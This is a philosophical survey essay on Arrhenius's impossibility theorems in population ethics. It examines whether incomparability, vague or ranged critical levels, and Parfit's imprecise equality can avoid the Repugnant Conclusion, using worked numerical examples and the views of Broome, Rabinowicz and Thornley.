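# Vagueness, Incomparability and Imprecise Value as Responses to Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems

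## What Arrhenius's theorems prove, and what giving up completeness or precision could change

Population axiology studies when one population is better than another, where the two may differ in how many people ever live, who they are and how well their lives go. The question comes up whenever a choice affects who will be born, because a ranking that covers only a fixed group of people can't guide such a choice. Ordinary cases listed in Greaves's *Population axiology* include whether to have another child, whether to give scarce medical resources to the young (who may still have children) or to the old, and how much to do about climate change.

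Welfare levels apply to whole lives, and two lives are at the same level if they are equally good for the people who live them. A life at the neutral level is neither good nor bad for the person living it. A life above that level has positive welfare and is worth living, while a life below it has negative welfare. Philosophers in the field compare populations that differ only in size and welfare, not in freedom, desert or anything else that might matter.

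The most obvious theory, total utilitarianism, ranks populations by the sum of their welfare. Ten billion people with excellent lives, at level 100, have a sum of 1,000 billion. If 1,001 billion people have lives barely worth living, at level 1, their sum is larger, so on this theory the second population is better. A large enough population at level 1 will have a larger sum than any population we start with. Total utilitarianism therefore implies that for any population of excellent lives, there is a better one in which every life is barely worth living. Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) founded much of the subject, named this claim the Repugnant Conclusion. He described the lives barely worth living as lives of muzak and potatoes, or as lives whose ecstasies only just outweigh their agonies. Most philosophers who have written about the conclusion find it unacceptable.

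### The theorems

It is easy enough to write down a theory that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. Average utilitarianism does, but on that theory adding a few people in misery can be better than adding many people with decent lives, because the larger group may pull the average down further. Gustaf Arrhenius, a philosopher in Stockholm, has proved that some trouble of this sort is unavoidable. Each of his impossibility theorems starts from a short list of plausible conditions and derives a contradiction from the assumption that some ranking meets them all. The strongest is the one that Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, built on these five:

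- Egalitarian Dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than everyone in the second, the first is better.
- General Non-Extreme Priority: raising enough people from barely good lives to excellent ones is at least as good as giving one other person a slight gain, whatever that person's level.
- Non-Elitism: gains that bring enough worse-off people up to a best-off person's new level can outweigh a slight loss to that person.
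- Weak Non-Sadism: there is some number of lives at some negative level such that adding them is never better than, or incomparable with, adding lives worth living.
- Weak Quality Addition: whatever population one starts from, there are some equal population of excellent lives and some number of very bad lives such that adding the excellent lives is at least as good as adding the very bad ones together with any number of barely good ones.

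The last condition is aimed at people who accept the Repugnant Conclusion. If they reject it, they must also accept that enough barely good lives can make up for any amount of horrible suffering. Thomas, in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, found a mistake in the proof and repaired it with a small concession, which is that the same very bad lives must be used for every starting population. Thomas thinks the result is hardly less repugnant. Greaves sees choosing a theory in population ethics as choosing which intuition one is most willing to give up.

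### Two routes to the Repugnant Conclusion

The full proof is long, but two shorter arguments show most of how it works. The first needs only two assumptions besides the transitivity of "better than". The Quantity Condition is that for any two positive welfare levels (levels at which life is worth living), the second slightly lower than the first, and for any number *n*, there is a larger number *m* such that *m* lives at the lower level are better than *n* lives at the higher. Small Steps, which Arrhenius calls Finite Fine-grainedness, is that one can get from any high welfare level to any low one in finitely many slight reductions. Each reduction might be a minor pain, or a minute or two less of life. In *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, Arrhenius combines these assumptions as follows.

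1. Let *n*₁ people live at some very high level *w*₁. By Small Steps there is a finite list of levels *w*₁, *w*₂, …, *w*ᵣ, each slightly below the one before, with *w*ᵣ positive but very low.
2. By the Quantity Condition there is a number *n*₂ such that *n*₂ people at *w*₂ are better than *n*₁ people at *w*₁. There is likewise a number *n*₃ such that *n*₃ people at *w*₃ are better than *n*₂ people at *w*₂, and so on down to *n*ᵣ people at *w*ᵣ.
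3. "Better than" is transitive, so *n*ᵣ people at *w*ᵣ are better than *n*₁ people at *w*₁.
4. The starting population could have been any population of excellent lives. That is the Repugnant Conclusion.

Suppose the levels run from 100 down to 1 and that doubling the population is enough at each step. After 99 steps, a population of ten billion has grown to about 6 × 10³⁹. This number is absurdly large, but the argument only requires it to be finite.

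This impossibility result is not yet very impressive, since Arrhenius (2000) concedes in *Future Generations* that people who reject the Repugnant Conclusion will probably also reject the Quantity Condition. The second route is harder to reject. It relies on Dominance Addition, which says that raising everyone's welfare and adding lives worth living makes a population better, and on the Inequality Aversion Condition, which says that for any group of best-off people there is some number of worst-off people such that it is better for everyone to have the same welfare, at a given level above that of the worst-off.

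We start with a population A of excellent lives. If we make everyone in A slightly better off and add a large group of people with somewhat lower positive welfare, the resulting population, A+, is better than A by Dominance Addition. If we then give everyone in A+ the same welfare, at a level between those of the two groups, the resulting population, B, is better than A+ by Inequality Aversion, provided the added group was large enough. B is larger than A, but its members are worse off. Repeating these two steps enough times leads to a vast population Z of lives barely worth living, which is better than A by transitivity.

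Thomas shows that gradual steps are not even necessary. Suppose we raise ten billion people from level 100 to 101, add a crowd at level 1, and then level everyone at 2. A total utilitarian would call the levelling an improvement if the crowd exceeded 990 billion. Inequality Aversion doesn't specify a number, but it implies that some number is large enough.

Anyone who rejects Inequality Aversion, perhaps because a fall from 101 to 2 asks a great deal of the best-off, must also give up Non-Elitism or Small Steps. Non-Elitism concerns only slight losses, but it implies Inequality Aversion if Small Steps holds. Suppose one person is at level 5 and 120 people are at level 1, and suppose ten people's gains are always enough to offset one person's slight loss. By Non-Elitism, it is no loss overall if the one person drops to 4 while ten people rise from 1 to 4. Each of the eleven people now at level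 4 can then drop to 3, with ten more people rising from 1 to 3 each time, until all 121 people are at level 3. The same procedure works for any starting group and any finite number of levels. Thomas later challenged Small Steps.

### What completeness contributes

Completeness is the assumption that, of any two things, at least one is at least as good as the other. Two populations are incomparable (many authors write "incommensurable") if neither is at least as good as the other. Populations are often very hard to compare in practice, so it is natural to suspect that the theorems tacitly assume completeness.

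Arrhenius's later impossibility theorems do not assume completeness. An earlier theorem did assume that all populations that differ only in size and welfare can be compared. Arrhenius (1999), in *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions*, deliberately removed this assumption, and his later work defines a population axiology as a transitive ranking that need not be complete. Pointing out that some populations are incomparable therefore does not refute these theorems. Their conditions are claims that one population is better than another, or at least as good, and a contradiction follows if all of them are true. Incomparability instead offers a new reason for thinking that one of the conditions is false.

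The Quantity Condition requires only that *some* larger number of people be enough to make a population at the next level down better. To deny it at a given step, one must hold that, for some population at one level, no population at the next level down is better, even one a trillion times larger. It is not enough that a somewhat larger population is hard to compare with the first. If at every step some number, however enormous, is large enough, the chain continues to the last step.

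If the ranking is complete, blocking the chain means accepting that, at some step, enough lives at one welfare level are better than any number at the next level down. Andersson sets out a proof of this by Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz in his chapter of *Value Incommensurability*, a volume he edited with Herlitz that collects much of the recent debate. Suppose there are three welfare levels, high, middle and low, and some number *h* of high lives is better than any number of low ones. Either those *h* lives are also better than any number of middle lives, or there is some number *k* of middle lives that they are not better than. In the second case, completeness implies that the *k* middle lives are at least as good as the *h* high ones, so by transitivity they are better than any number of low lives. Either way, lives on one side of one of the two drops are lexically superior to those just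 below, meaning that enough of the former are better than any number of the latter, even though more of the latter is always better. The result holds however many intermediate levels are added, which is awkward because the two levels may then differ by as little as a minor pain.

That proof uses completeness only once, to infer from "not better" that "the other is at least as good". Without completeness, there need not be a slight drop at which the upper lives beat every number of lower ones. There need only be a slight drop at which no number of lower lives beats the upper ones. This is much easier to believe, which is the main attraction of incomparability here.

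### Four readings of a hard comparison

The standard evidence that "better", "worse" and "equally good" do not cover every case is the small-improvement test, which Joseph Raz proposed in the 1980s. Parfit's example is a choice of career. Suppose that a woman's life as a writer would be neither better nor worse than her life as a doctor. If the two lives were equally good, then a slightly more successful life as a writer, which is better than the first, would also be better than life as a doctor. Often it does not seem to be. So the original two lives are not equally good, even though neither is better. Philosophers agree fairly widely that this pattern occurs but disagree about what explains it.

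Raz concluded that the two lives are incomparable. Ruth Chang thinks they can be compared, and that they stand in a fourth relation, parity, which is as positive a relation as better, worse and equally good. Parfit called such things imprecisely equally good, meaning that neither is better, but a third thing could be better than one without being better than the other, or worse than one without being worse than the other. His example was Einstein and Bach. Einstein was plainly a greater genius than many bad composers, and Bach than many bad physicists, so comparison is possible, but it would be silly to suppose that the two were exactly equal in genius. Parfit insisted that the imprecision would remain even if we knew all the facts. Arrhenius treats Parfit's relation as similar to parity but distinct from it.

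John Broome's explanation is that "better than" is vague and has borderline cases, as "bald" does. A sharpening is one admissible way of making a vague term precise, and a claim is determinately true if it is true on every sharpening. On some sharpenings the writer's life is better and on others the doctor's is, so neither is determinately better. This account adds no fourth relation to "better than", "worse than" and "equally good", and the ranking may be complete on each sharpening.

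If every sharpening is complete, and the Repugnant Conclusion is false on all of them, the argument about high, middle and low lives applies to each one. Every sharpening then has a slight drop in welfare at which enough lives above are better than any number below. The drop can fall in different places on different sharpenings, so there need be no particular step at which the break determinately occurs. At any step where some sharpening puts it, no number of extra lives makes the larger population determinately better. Andersson defends a view of this kind about a parallel chain of pains that grow milder and longer. The view may be little comfort, because it still makes it determinately true that there is a sharp break somewhere, which a defender of incomparability, parity or imprecise equality can deny.

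### Why Arrhenius adds the Quality Condition

The simplest way to use incomparability would be to apply it directly to the two ends of the chain. If some large population of excellent lives is incomparable with every larger population of barely good lives, then none of those larger populations is better, and the Repugnant Conclusion, as worded, is false.

Arrhenius calls this an unsatisfactory way out. People who reject the Repugnant Conclusion believe that the excellent population is better, not that it is incomparable with the larger one. Arrhenius allows that some excellent populations might be incomparable with some barely good ones, but not with all the larger ones. His theorems therefore use the Quality Condition or a relative of it: some population whose members all have the same very high welfare is at least as good as every population with very low positive welfare. The condition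 is weak because it requires only one such population, except that incomparability cannot satisfy it.

The Quality Condition is also needed to derive a contradiction once completeness is dropped. In the thesis, Dominance Addition is only the claim that the enlarged and improved population is *not worse*. With that version, as Thomas points out, the second route no longer establishes the Repugnant Conclusion, only that the excellent population is not at least as good as the barely good one. These results would be equivalent if the ranking were complete. Without completeness, the second is weaker, and only the Quality Condition turns it into a contradiction.

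In a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's volume, Arrhenius also challenges defenders of incomparability to explain it by numbers and welfare alone, since the populations being compared differ in nothing else. By contrast, incomparability would be unsurprising if one population had more welfare and the other more liberty. Defenders also need to limit which populations are incomparable. Greaves discusses theories on which any two populations with different members are incomparable, and objects that adding one person would then not make things worse even if it turned everyone else's life from bliss into hell.

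None of this rules out incomparability in the middle of the chain. The doctor's life is incomparable with both of the writer's lives, even though one of the writer's lives is better than the other. In the same way, a population of excellent lives could be better than every population of barely good lives even if, at each step down between them, a large enough population with slightly worse lives is incomparable with the one above it.

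## A vague or incomplete critical level

The best-developed theories that put incomparability into the chain grew out of a complete one, critical-level utilitarianism, which the economists Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson proposed in 1984. On total utilitarianism, every extra life worth living makes a population better. On the critical-level theory, an extra life makes it better only if the person's welfare is above some fixed level *k*, the critical level, and makes it worse if the person's welfare is below *k*. The value of a population of *n* people with welfare *u*₁, *u*₂, …, *u*ₙ is

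(*u*₁ − *k*) + (*u*₂ − *k*) + … + (*u*ₙ − *k*),

and one population is better than another if its value is higher. Total utilitarianism is the special case in which *k* is 0.

Suppose *k* is 10. A hundred people at level 100 then have a value of 9,000, while people at level 2 count for −8 each, so no number of them is better. This avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. But a life at level 5 also counts against a population, even though it is good for the person living it. A hundred people in torment at level −50 have a value of −6,000, and 1,201 people at level 5 have a value of −6,005, so the population in torment is better. More generally, for any population with negative welfare, some population with positive welfare is worse. Arrhenius calls this the Very Sadistic Conclusion in *Incommensurability and Vagueness in Population Axiology*.

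Lowering *k* makes this a little less shocking, because the lives that count against a population are then less good. But lives just above the critical level are then barely worth living, and enough of them are better than any number of excellent lives. Middling levels have problems too. *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* (2025) points out that one person just above such a level is better than a vast population living exactly at it.

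### A range of levels, or one vague level

Broome complained in 1992 that a single critical level is hard to identify and justify. According to *The structure of critical sets* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga 2025), Blackorby and Donaldson replied by suggesting a range of levels. *Quasi-orderings and population ethics* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson 1996) then presented the formal theory. On this theory, one population is at least as good as another of a different size only if its value is at least as high for every critical level *k* in the range. If the first population has the higher value at some levels and the second at others, the two are incomparable. The theory still ranks populations of the same size by total welfare.

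Broome's own theory uses the same arithmetic. He holds that there is just one critical level, but that it is vague which level it is. Each *k* in the range is a sharpening, and where the sharpenings rank two populations differently, it is indeterminate which population is better.

Let the range run from 0 to 10, and compare a hundred excellent lives with a crowd at level 2.

| Critical level *k* | 100 people at 100 | 10,000 people at 2 | 1,000,000 people at 2 |
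|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 2,000,000 |
| 1 | 9,900 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 9,800 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 9,000 | −80,000 | −8,000,000 |

The hundred people are better than a population of up to 5,000 at level 2 on every *k*. Above 5,000, some values of *k* favour the larger population and others favour the hundred. This remains true however large the population grows, because only critical levels below 2 can favour it. Above 5,000, the two populations are therefore incomparable on the first theory, and on Broome's it is indeterminate which is better.

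The same thing happens when we compare a hundred people in torment at −50 with *m* people at level 5. At *k* = 0 the second population is better. At *k* = 10 the values are −6,000 and −5*m*, so the tormented population is better for every *m* above 1,200. For such *m*, neither theory implies that the tormented population is better, but neither implies that it is worse.

The lower end of the range has to reach 0 for this to work. If the range ran from 5 to 10, 1,834 people at level 2 would be worse than the hundred in torment for every *k* in the range, and the Very Sadistic Conclusion would return in full. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2025), in *Population ethics with thresholds*, confirm that a range from 0 to some positive level avoids both the Repugnant Conclusion and the claim that adding bad lives can be better than adding good ones. Such a range also never makes it worse to add lives worth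 living.

Their other 2025 paper corrects a mistake found throughout the earlier literature, including in some of Bossert's own work. Some writers define "better" as "better on every level in the range" and others as "at least as good on every level, and better on some", and many took the two to be equivalent. The definitions differ when a life is added at an endpoint of the range. If the range runs from 0 to 10 inclusive, adding a life at exactly 10 is an improvement on the second definition, but on the first the new population is incomparable with the original. This difference doesn't affect the disputes below.

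### Where the chain stops

Suppose welfare falls by one unit at each step of the chain from 100 down to 1. As long as both levels are above 10, a large enough population at the lower level is better on every *k*. From 12 to 11, for instance, anything more than twice as many people is enough. This is no longer true at the step from 11 to 10. At *k* = 10, people at level 10 add nothing, so no number of them is better than one person at 11. At *k* = 0, more than 10% more people is enough. So the incomplete theory rejects the Quantity Condition at this step, and every sufficiently large population at level 10 is incomparable with the one at level 11. The same is true of the remaining nine steps.

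On Broome's theory, which steps fail depends on the sharpening. If *k* is 7, for example, the step from 8 to 7 fails, because a single life at 8 is better than any number at 7. The step from 11 to 10 fails only if *k* is 10, and the step from 6 to 5 fails if *k* is 5 or more. If *k* is 0, no step fails, the theory is total utilitarianism, and the Repugnant Conclusion is true. Broome's theory therefore makes the Repugnant Conclusion indeterminate, whereas the incomplete theory makes it false.

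Neither theory implies that the excellent lives at the top of the chain are better than every large population at the bottom. They could be if incomparability were confined to the middle of the chain, but on these theories the first and last populations are themselves incomparable, or their ranking is indeterminate.

### Broome's case against a neutral range

A range of critical levels fits a common belief about procreation, which Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, calls the intuition of neutrality. Most of us think it bad to create a miserable person, and perhaps good to create a supremely happy one, but neither good nor bad in itself to add a person at any level in a wide range between. Broome shares this intuition but sees that "neutral" cannot mean "equally good". If adding someone at level 3 and adding someone at level 8 were both as good as adding nobody, they would be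 as good as each other, but the second is plainly better. So if there is a neutral range, adding a person within it must produce a population incomparable with the original.

Broome nevertheless rejects the neutral range. One of his arguments is that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability. The upper edge of the range is surely vague, so suppose it is indeterminate whether adding a life at level 10 makes a population better. It is determinate that adding it does not make the population worse, because level 10 is better than level 5, say, which lies safely inside the range. Broome ruled out such cases with what he called the collapsing principle, that if one thing is determinately not worse than another, and not determinately not better, then it is determinately better. There would then be no borderline cases at the edge. Since the vagueness is hard to deny, Broome concluded that no level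 lies determinately inside a neutral range.

This argument now looks weak. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, uses a counterexample from Erik Carlson. Two philosophers are equally good except that only the first has rhetorical skill, and it is indeterminate whether rhetorical skill counts towards being a good philosopher. The first may be better but cannot be worse. Adding a person near the edge of the range is similar, since the populations differ in a single feature that may or may not be an improvement. Broome, in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, now concedes that the principle is not universally true, though he still thinks it may hold in ordinary cases.

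In the same chapter Broome offers a second formal argument for vagueness, which he admits is inconclusive. The higher an added person's welfare, the closer the addition should be to being an improvement. Vagueness explains this, because adding a life at 7 is an improvement on every sharpening that sets the critical level below 7, while adding a life at 3 is an improvement only on those that set it below 3. If both additions are determinately neither better nor worse than adding nobody, it is harder to see how one could be closer to being an improvement than the other.

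Broome's more serious objection is that a neutral range is greedy. Suppose we add one person at level 5 while someone who already exists loses 3 units of welfare. The change in value is (5 − *k*) − 3, or 2 − *k*, which is positive if *k* is below 2 and negative if it is above. So the result is incomparable with the original. Yet the loss is bad and the addition is supposed to be neutral, and a bad thing plus a neutral thing should be bad overall. The same problem arises with larger losses. If a hundred people fall from level 100 to −50, adding 3,001 people at level 5 is enough to make the overall change not worse.

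Broome thinks this prevents us from using the intuition as we want to. He estimates that global warming will kill tens of millions of people. We feel entitled to call it bad without working out how it will change the number of people who ever live, because we take that change to be neutral. But the change will probably be large, since a few extra people now mean extra people in every later generation. If there is a neutral range, a large change in numbers can cancel the badness of the deaths. Even a change in taxes would be hard to call good or bad. Broome finds this absurd and gives up the neutral range.

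### Rabinowicz's defence

Rabinowicz replies that Broome uses "neutral" in two senses. In the stronger sense, adding a neutral thing leaves the value of the world unchanged, so adding it to a loss should still leave a loss. The intuition uses only the weaker sense, in which an extra person makes the world neither better nor worse. That can be true because the new world is incomparable with the original, in which case the two are not equal in value. The weaker claim therefore doesn't imply that we can ignore the extra person when other things change too.

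This seems right as a reading of the intuition as Broome first states it. But it preserves less than one might hope, because Broome is also right that people rely on the stronger sense whenever they leave population out of a calculation. On Rabinowicz's view, they can't leave it out. He points out that they can't on Broome's view either, since the change of 2 − *k* is indeterminate on the vague theory, just as it is incomparable on the incomparability theory. Broome accepts this, but replies that he never offered vagueness as an account of neutrality.

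Rabinowicz also offers an explanation of why additions should be incomparable. On his account, one thing is better than another if we ought to prefer it, and two things are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either. Each critical level in the range yields one permissible way of ranking populations, and a person may also, more cautiously, use several levels at once. Broome's theory looks dogmatic by comparison, because a single critical level allows only one correct set of preferences, even if it is indeterminate which. Rabinowicz's account may also supply the gradation Broome wanted, since more of the permissible rankings favour adding a life at 7 than favour adding one at 3.

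Cases involving risk, however, count against incompleteness. In *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) defend negative dominance, the principle that one lottery is better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second. Together with a principle about improving individuals' prospects and modest further assumptions, negative dominance rules out many forms of incompleteness. *What Forms for Incomplete Population Ethics* (2024) applies negative dominance to critical levels. If we rank lotteries by expected value on every critical level *k* in a set, adding negative dominance reduces the set to a single level.

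A small case shows the conflict. One option adds a person at level 6 for certain, with a value of 6 − *k*. The other is a coin toss between adding nobody and adding two people at level 5, with an expected value of 5 − *k*. The first option is better for every *k*. But adding one person at 6 is incomparable with adding nobody (6 − *k* can have either sign) and with adding two people at 5 (the difference is *k* − 4). So the better option's only outcome is not better than either outcome of the worse one. A vague critical level avoids this, because on each sharpening the first option's outcome *is* better than at least one outcome of the second, although which one varies. This seems a stronger reason to prefer Broome's version than the collapsing principle.

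### Thornley's objections

In *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, Thornley gives a version of the greediness objection that doesn't depend on what "neutral" means. Take a hundred people at level 100 and add 3,001 people at level 5, whose lives contain some happiness and no suffering. At *k* = 10 the total value is −6,005, lower than the value of a hundred people in torment at −50. So a population with nothing bad in it is not better than one that may contain nothing good. Thornley shows that something similar follows wherever we put the range. A range wider than a single point includes lives with only a little happiness, lives with only a little suffering, or lives further from a blank life, which has nothing good or bad in it.

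The edges of the range also cause trouble. Suppose two kinds of life contain only happiness, one just above level 10 and the other just below. A single life of the first kind is not worse than any number of the second, even if the second population contains a trillion times as much happiness. This is milder than the corresponding result for a single critical level, on which the one life would be *better* than all the others. But we would expect such a break only where happiness gives way to blankness, or blankness to suffering, and the two edges of a range cannot both be at the same place.

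Thornley's last objection is that a critical range explains too little, because *k* cancels out when two populations are the same size, which makes the comparison always complete. Yet a turbulent life of highs and lows and a drab life of muzak and potatoes seem to pass the small-improvement test as well as any two careers do, since adding ketchup improves the drab life without making it better than the turbulent one. Thornley instead locates the imprecision in how much of a good it takes to outweigh a given bad, so it arises first within lives and then carries over to populations.

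### Arrhenius's reply

Arrhenius also raises a different objection about greediness, which is that incomparability persists as numbers grow. Suppose a crowd at level 2 has a total welfare only just above that of the hundred excellent lives. People who reject the Repugnant Conclusion will think the hundred better, and would still think so if the crowd were far larger. People who accept it may hesitate at this size, but will judge the crowd better once it is large enough. Neither group thinks that the two populations remain incomparable however large the crowd becomes.

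A defender can answer that the incomparability has to persist, because if it ended with the crowd being better, that would be the Repugnant Conclusion. The thresholds paper by Bossert and colleagues introduces theories with a more modest incomparability, on which a population must beat another of a different size by a fixed margin to count as better. If the margin is 1,000 and the critical level is 0, 5,500 people at level 2 are better than the hundred at level 100. With the same margin and a critical level of 10, the hundred in torment are better than 1,400 people at level 5. The original dilemma therefore returns with slightly larger numbers. To escape it, the zone of incomparability has to widen as the difference in population size grows.

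So the defender needs a reason, drawn from welfare and numbers alone, for such extensive incomparability. Arrhenius considers three. The first is that we cannot compare one person's welfare with another's. This would produce far too much incomparability, and Blackorby and his co-authors cannot use it because their formula adds up different people's welfare. The second is that some lives are incomparable with each other, such as one with more joy and friendship and one with greater achievements. Their theory excludes this too, because it measures all welfare on a single scale. Even without that restriction, it would be bizarre to hold that a hellish life is incomparable in welfare with a flourishing one.

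The third and most tempting candidate is that we may be unable to weigh a great many small gains against a few large losses. Arrhenius objects that the two populations may consist of entirely different people, in which case nobody gains or loses in moving from one to the other. He adds that, in any case, the comparison should stop being difficult once there are enough gainers. Nebel (2015), in *Incommensurability in Population Ethics*, reaches the related conclusion that a mere difference in the number of people, even within some range, is not enough for incomparability.

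Rabinowicz's permissible preferences are the obvious reply, but they seem to turn the question into one about which preferences are permissible, without settling it. We can grant that people may reasonably set the critical level at 2 or at 8, but at *k* = 10 the theory also requires us to grant that it is permissible to prefer a hundred tormented lives to a large number of mildly good ones, which is much harder to accept.

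The theorems also still apply. For any number of excellent lives, the verdicts conflict once there are more than fifty times as many people at level 2, so no excellent population is at least as good as every barely good one, and the Quality Condition fails. For any number of lives at −50, the verdicts conflict once there are more than twelve times as many at level 5, so Weak Non-Sadism fails.

Rabinowicz suggests a way to save the second condition. Suppose that lives in the range are neither better nor worse for the people living them than never existing, so that a life is worth living only if it is above 10. Then adding lives worth living is always better than adding bad ones. The drawback is that 9,001 people at level 11 are now better than the hundred at level 100, whatever *k* is. Rabinowicz thinks this is not really repugnant, because a range of welfare lies between such lives and bad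 ones. He admits that a population of terrible lives would still be incomparable with some much larger number of lives in the range.

In Arrhenius's view, replacing incomparability with vagueness does not help with any of this. It implies that for any number of hellish lives, there is some number of good lives such that it is indeterminate which it would be better to add. But he says we think we can say with confidence that adding the good lives is better. Vagueness is plausible where we hesitate, and hardly anyone hesitates in this case. Broome's view is closer to this than one might expect. In a passage of *Weighing Lives* that Arrhenius quotes, Broome writes that a high critical level makes the Repugnant Conclusion less uncomfortable but the Sadistic Conclusion more so. The best he hopes for is a compromise that strains our intuitions no more than we can tolerate, and he sees "no guarantee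 that this is possible."

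## Parfit's imprecise equality and Arrhenius's replies

Accepting a range of critical levels means giving up the belief that enough excellent lives are better than any number of barely good ones. In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) tried to keep this belief by limiting failures of comparison to populations closer together in the chain.

Parfit starts from the claim that many truths about value are imprecise. One ordeal may be exactly twice as bad as another if the pain is equally intense and lasts twice as long. But five minutes of ecstasy could not be precisely 7.6 times better than ten hours of amusement, because intensity and length have no precise relative importance. As with Einstein and Bach, more knowledge or sharper words would not make the comparison precise. In a reply to a critic, Parfit (2017) distinguished imprecision from indeterminacy, which he thought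 arises when a question has no answer. He thought the question about Einstein and Bach does have an answer, namely that they were imprecisely equally great. On the theory with a vague critical level, by contrast, it is indeterminate which of two populations is better.

Imprecise equality is not transitive, because the doctor's career can be imprecisely equal to each of two writing careers even when one of those is better than the other. For the same reason, neither "not worse than" nor "not better than" is transitive. All three relations would be transitive if the goodness of each career were a position on a line, and Parfit thought people resist the point because they keep picturing such a line. So even though the first population in the chain is better than the last, no population has to be better than the next one down.

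Parfit called this theory the Imprecisionist Lexical View. On this view, each extra life worth living makes things better, and the value of such lives does not diminish as their number grows, but enough excellent lives are better than any number of barely good ones. These claims contradict each other on a linear scale, because the value of the barely good lives would have no upper limit but could never exceed that of enough excellent lives. Parfit concluded that we should give up the scale. He also drew no sharp line between excellent and lesser lives. There are zones in which populations are imprecisely equally good, surrounded by zones in which it is indeterminate whether one population is better or the two are imprecisely equally good.

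### Three arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion

The Continuum Argument, as Parfit called it, uses a chain of populations, each slightly worse off and much larger than the one before. Parfit rejected its main premise, which is close to the Quantity Condition. He held that the population one step down, however large, is at most imprecisely as good as the one above. One of his chains begins with the best lives open to adults and continues with the best lives open to people who stop developing at 12, at 11, and so on down to infancy. The lives at each step are not lexically inferior to those just above, but the adult lives are lexically superior to those of babies who never develop.

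Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, find it radical to deny that extra people can ever make up for a slight loss in welfare. The imprecise-equality view need not deny this at every step down in welfare, but it must do so at more than one. They credit this point to the philosopher Toby Handfield, who showed it in 2014. Suppose that some excellent population is better than any number of lives at the bottom level, and that imprecise equality holds only at the step from level 50 to level 49. At each step above that one, a large enough population at the lower level is better, so some population at 50 is better than the excellent one. Below it, every population at 49 is worse than some population at the bottom, which is worse than the excellent one. The population at 50 is therefore better than every population at 49, which contradicts the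 assumption that the two levels are imprecisely equal. The contradiction disappears if imprecise equality also holds at a second step.

Broome (2025), in *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy*, argues that we need not reject any step, because the argument as Parfit stated it is invalid. Parfit's premise guarantees only that, for each population, a larger population at *some* slightly lower level is better. The levels could run 100, 99, 98.5, 98.25 and so on, with each drop half the size of the last, and never reach 98. The Quantity Condition avoids this problem because it covers every slightly lower level, and Small Steps then supplies a finite chain. Broome thinks a premise strong enough to guarantee a finite sequence all the way down is attractive at first but not defensible.

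The Up Down Argument uses only three populations. In A, N people live at level 100. In Alpha, N people live at 200 and a million times as many live at 1. In Y, the same number of people as in Alpha all live at 2. Alpha seems better than A, since N people in Alpha are far better off than anyone in A and everyone else has a life worth living. Y has about twice as much welfare as Alpha, equally distributed. If that makes Y better than Alpha, Y is also better than A.

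Parfit agreed that Alpha is better than A but held that Y is worse than Alpha, because lives at level 2 contain no art or science, no deep love or friendship, and no achievements such as bringing up children well. This answer does not rely on imprecise equality. He allowed that we might still have a duty to choose Y over Alpha, in which case we ought to make things go worse.

If Y would be worse than Alpha however large the crowd, Inequality Aversion is false, and so is either Non-Elitism or Small Steps. Anyone who keeps Small Steps has to explain how gains to others, however many, could fail to outweigh a slight loss to one person.

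In Parfit's third argument, Raised A Plus has N people living at 101 and a million times as many at 95. B has as many people as Raised A Plus, all living at 99. Parfit thought it indefensible to deny that Raised A Plus is better than A. If B were also better than Raised A Plus, it would be better than A, and the same reasoning would lead from 99 to 98, to 97 and eventually to Z. So he denied that B is better than Raised A Plus. His claim (K) is that the two are imprecisely equally good, because B is better in total welfare and equality but worse in the quality of the best lives.

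Parfit admitted that (K) is not plausible in itself, since the best lives fall only from 101 to 99. He argued that an argument fails if rejecting one of its premises is less implausible than accepting its conclusion, and that (K) is less implausible than the Repugnant Conclusion. Arrhenius, crediting James Goodrich, points out that there are other ways to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, so Parfit's defence works only if (K) is the least implausible of them.

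### From numbers to quality

Parfit had earlier explained the imprecision differently. In 2014, in a set of unpublished notes titled *How we can avoid the repugnant conclusion* and a lecture for the Rolf Schock Prize, he proposed that two possible worlds are less precisely comparable when they contain different numbers of people. Arrhenius (2016) criticised this idea in *Population Ethics and Different-Number-Based Imprecision*. Their papers were to appear in the same issue of a journal, and according to Arrhenius, Parfit rewrote his at the last minute. The published version appealed to a conflict between quality and quantity, as Arrhenius had recommended to him, so the printed criticism addressed a view Parfit no longer held.

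The change mattered because several of the theorems' conditions compare populations of the same size. Raised A Plus and B have the same number of people. If imprecision comes only from differences in number, it does not prevent B from being better than Raised A Plus, and it gives no reason to reject Non-Elitism or Inequality Aversion.

The only comparison left to dispute is the one between A and Raised A Plus, and imprecision there is not enough. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024) give an argument of this kind in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*. Suppose we improve every life in A and add a huge crowd whose lives are barely worth living. By Inequality Aversion, some population Z of barely good lives is better than the result. If A is better than Z, as Parfit believed, then by transitivity A is also better than its own improved and enlarged version, not merely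 imprecisely equal to it. A rule that populations of different sizes are never comparable is even harder to believe, because it implies that a mostly miserable Stone Age population is no worse than a much larger one living in luxury.

### Is there a conflict of values?

Quality and quantity can conflict between populations of the same size, but Arrhenius doubts that they do between Raised A Plus and B. In the move from Raised A Plus to B, the best things in life get slightly worse for the N people who fall from 101 to 99, but they may improve by more for the far larger group who rise from 95 to 99. Both changes concern quality, and B can have both higher total quality and higher average quality. Alternatively, everyone may have the same good things in both populations, with B only spreading the pains more evenly.

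Parfit could answer that the quality of the best lives is what counts, and that this does decline. But then a loss of 2 for the best-off has to offset gains of 4 for a million times as many people. Parfit insisted that someone can care greatly about quality without being an elitist, who cares most about the best-off, but the difference is hard to see in this comparison.

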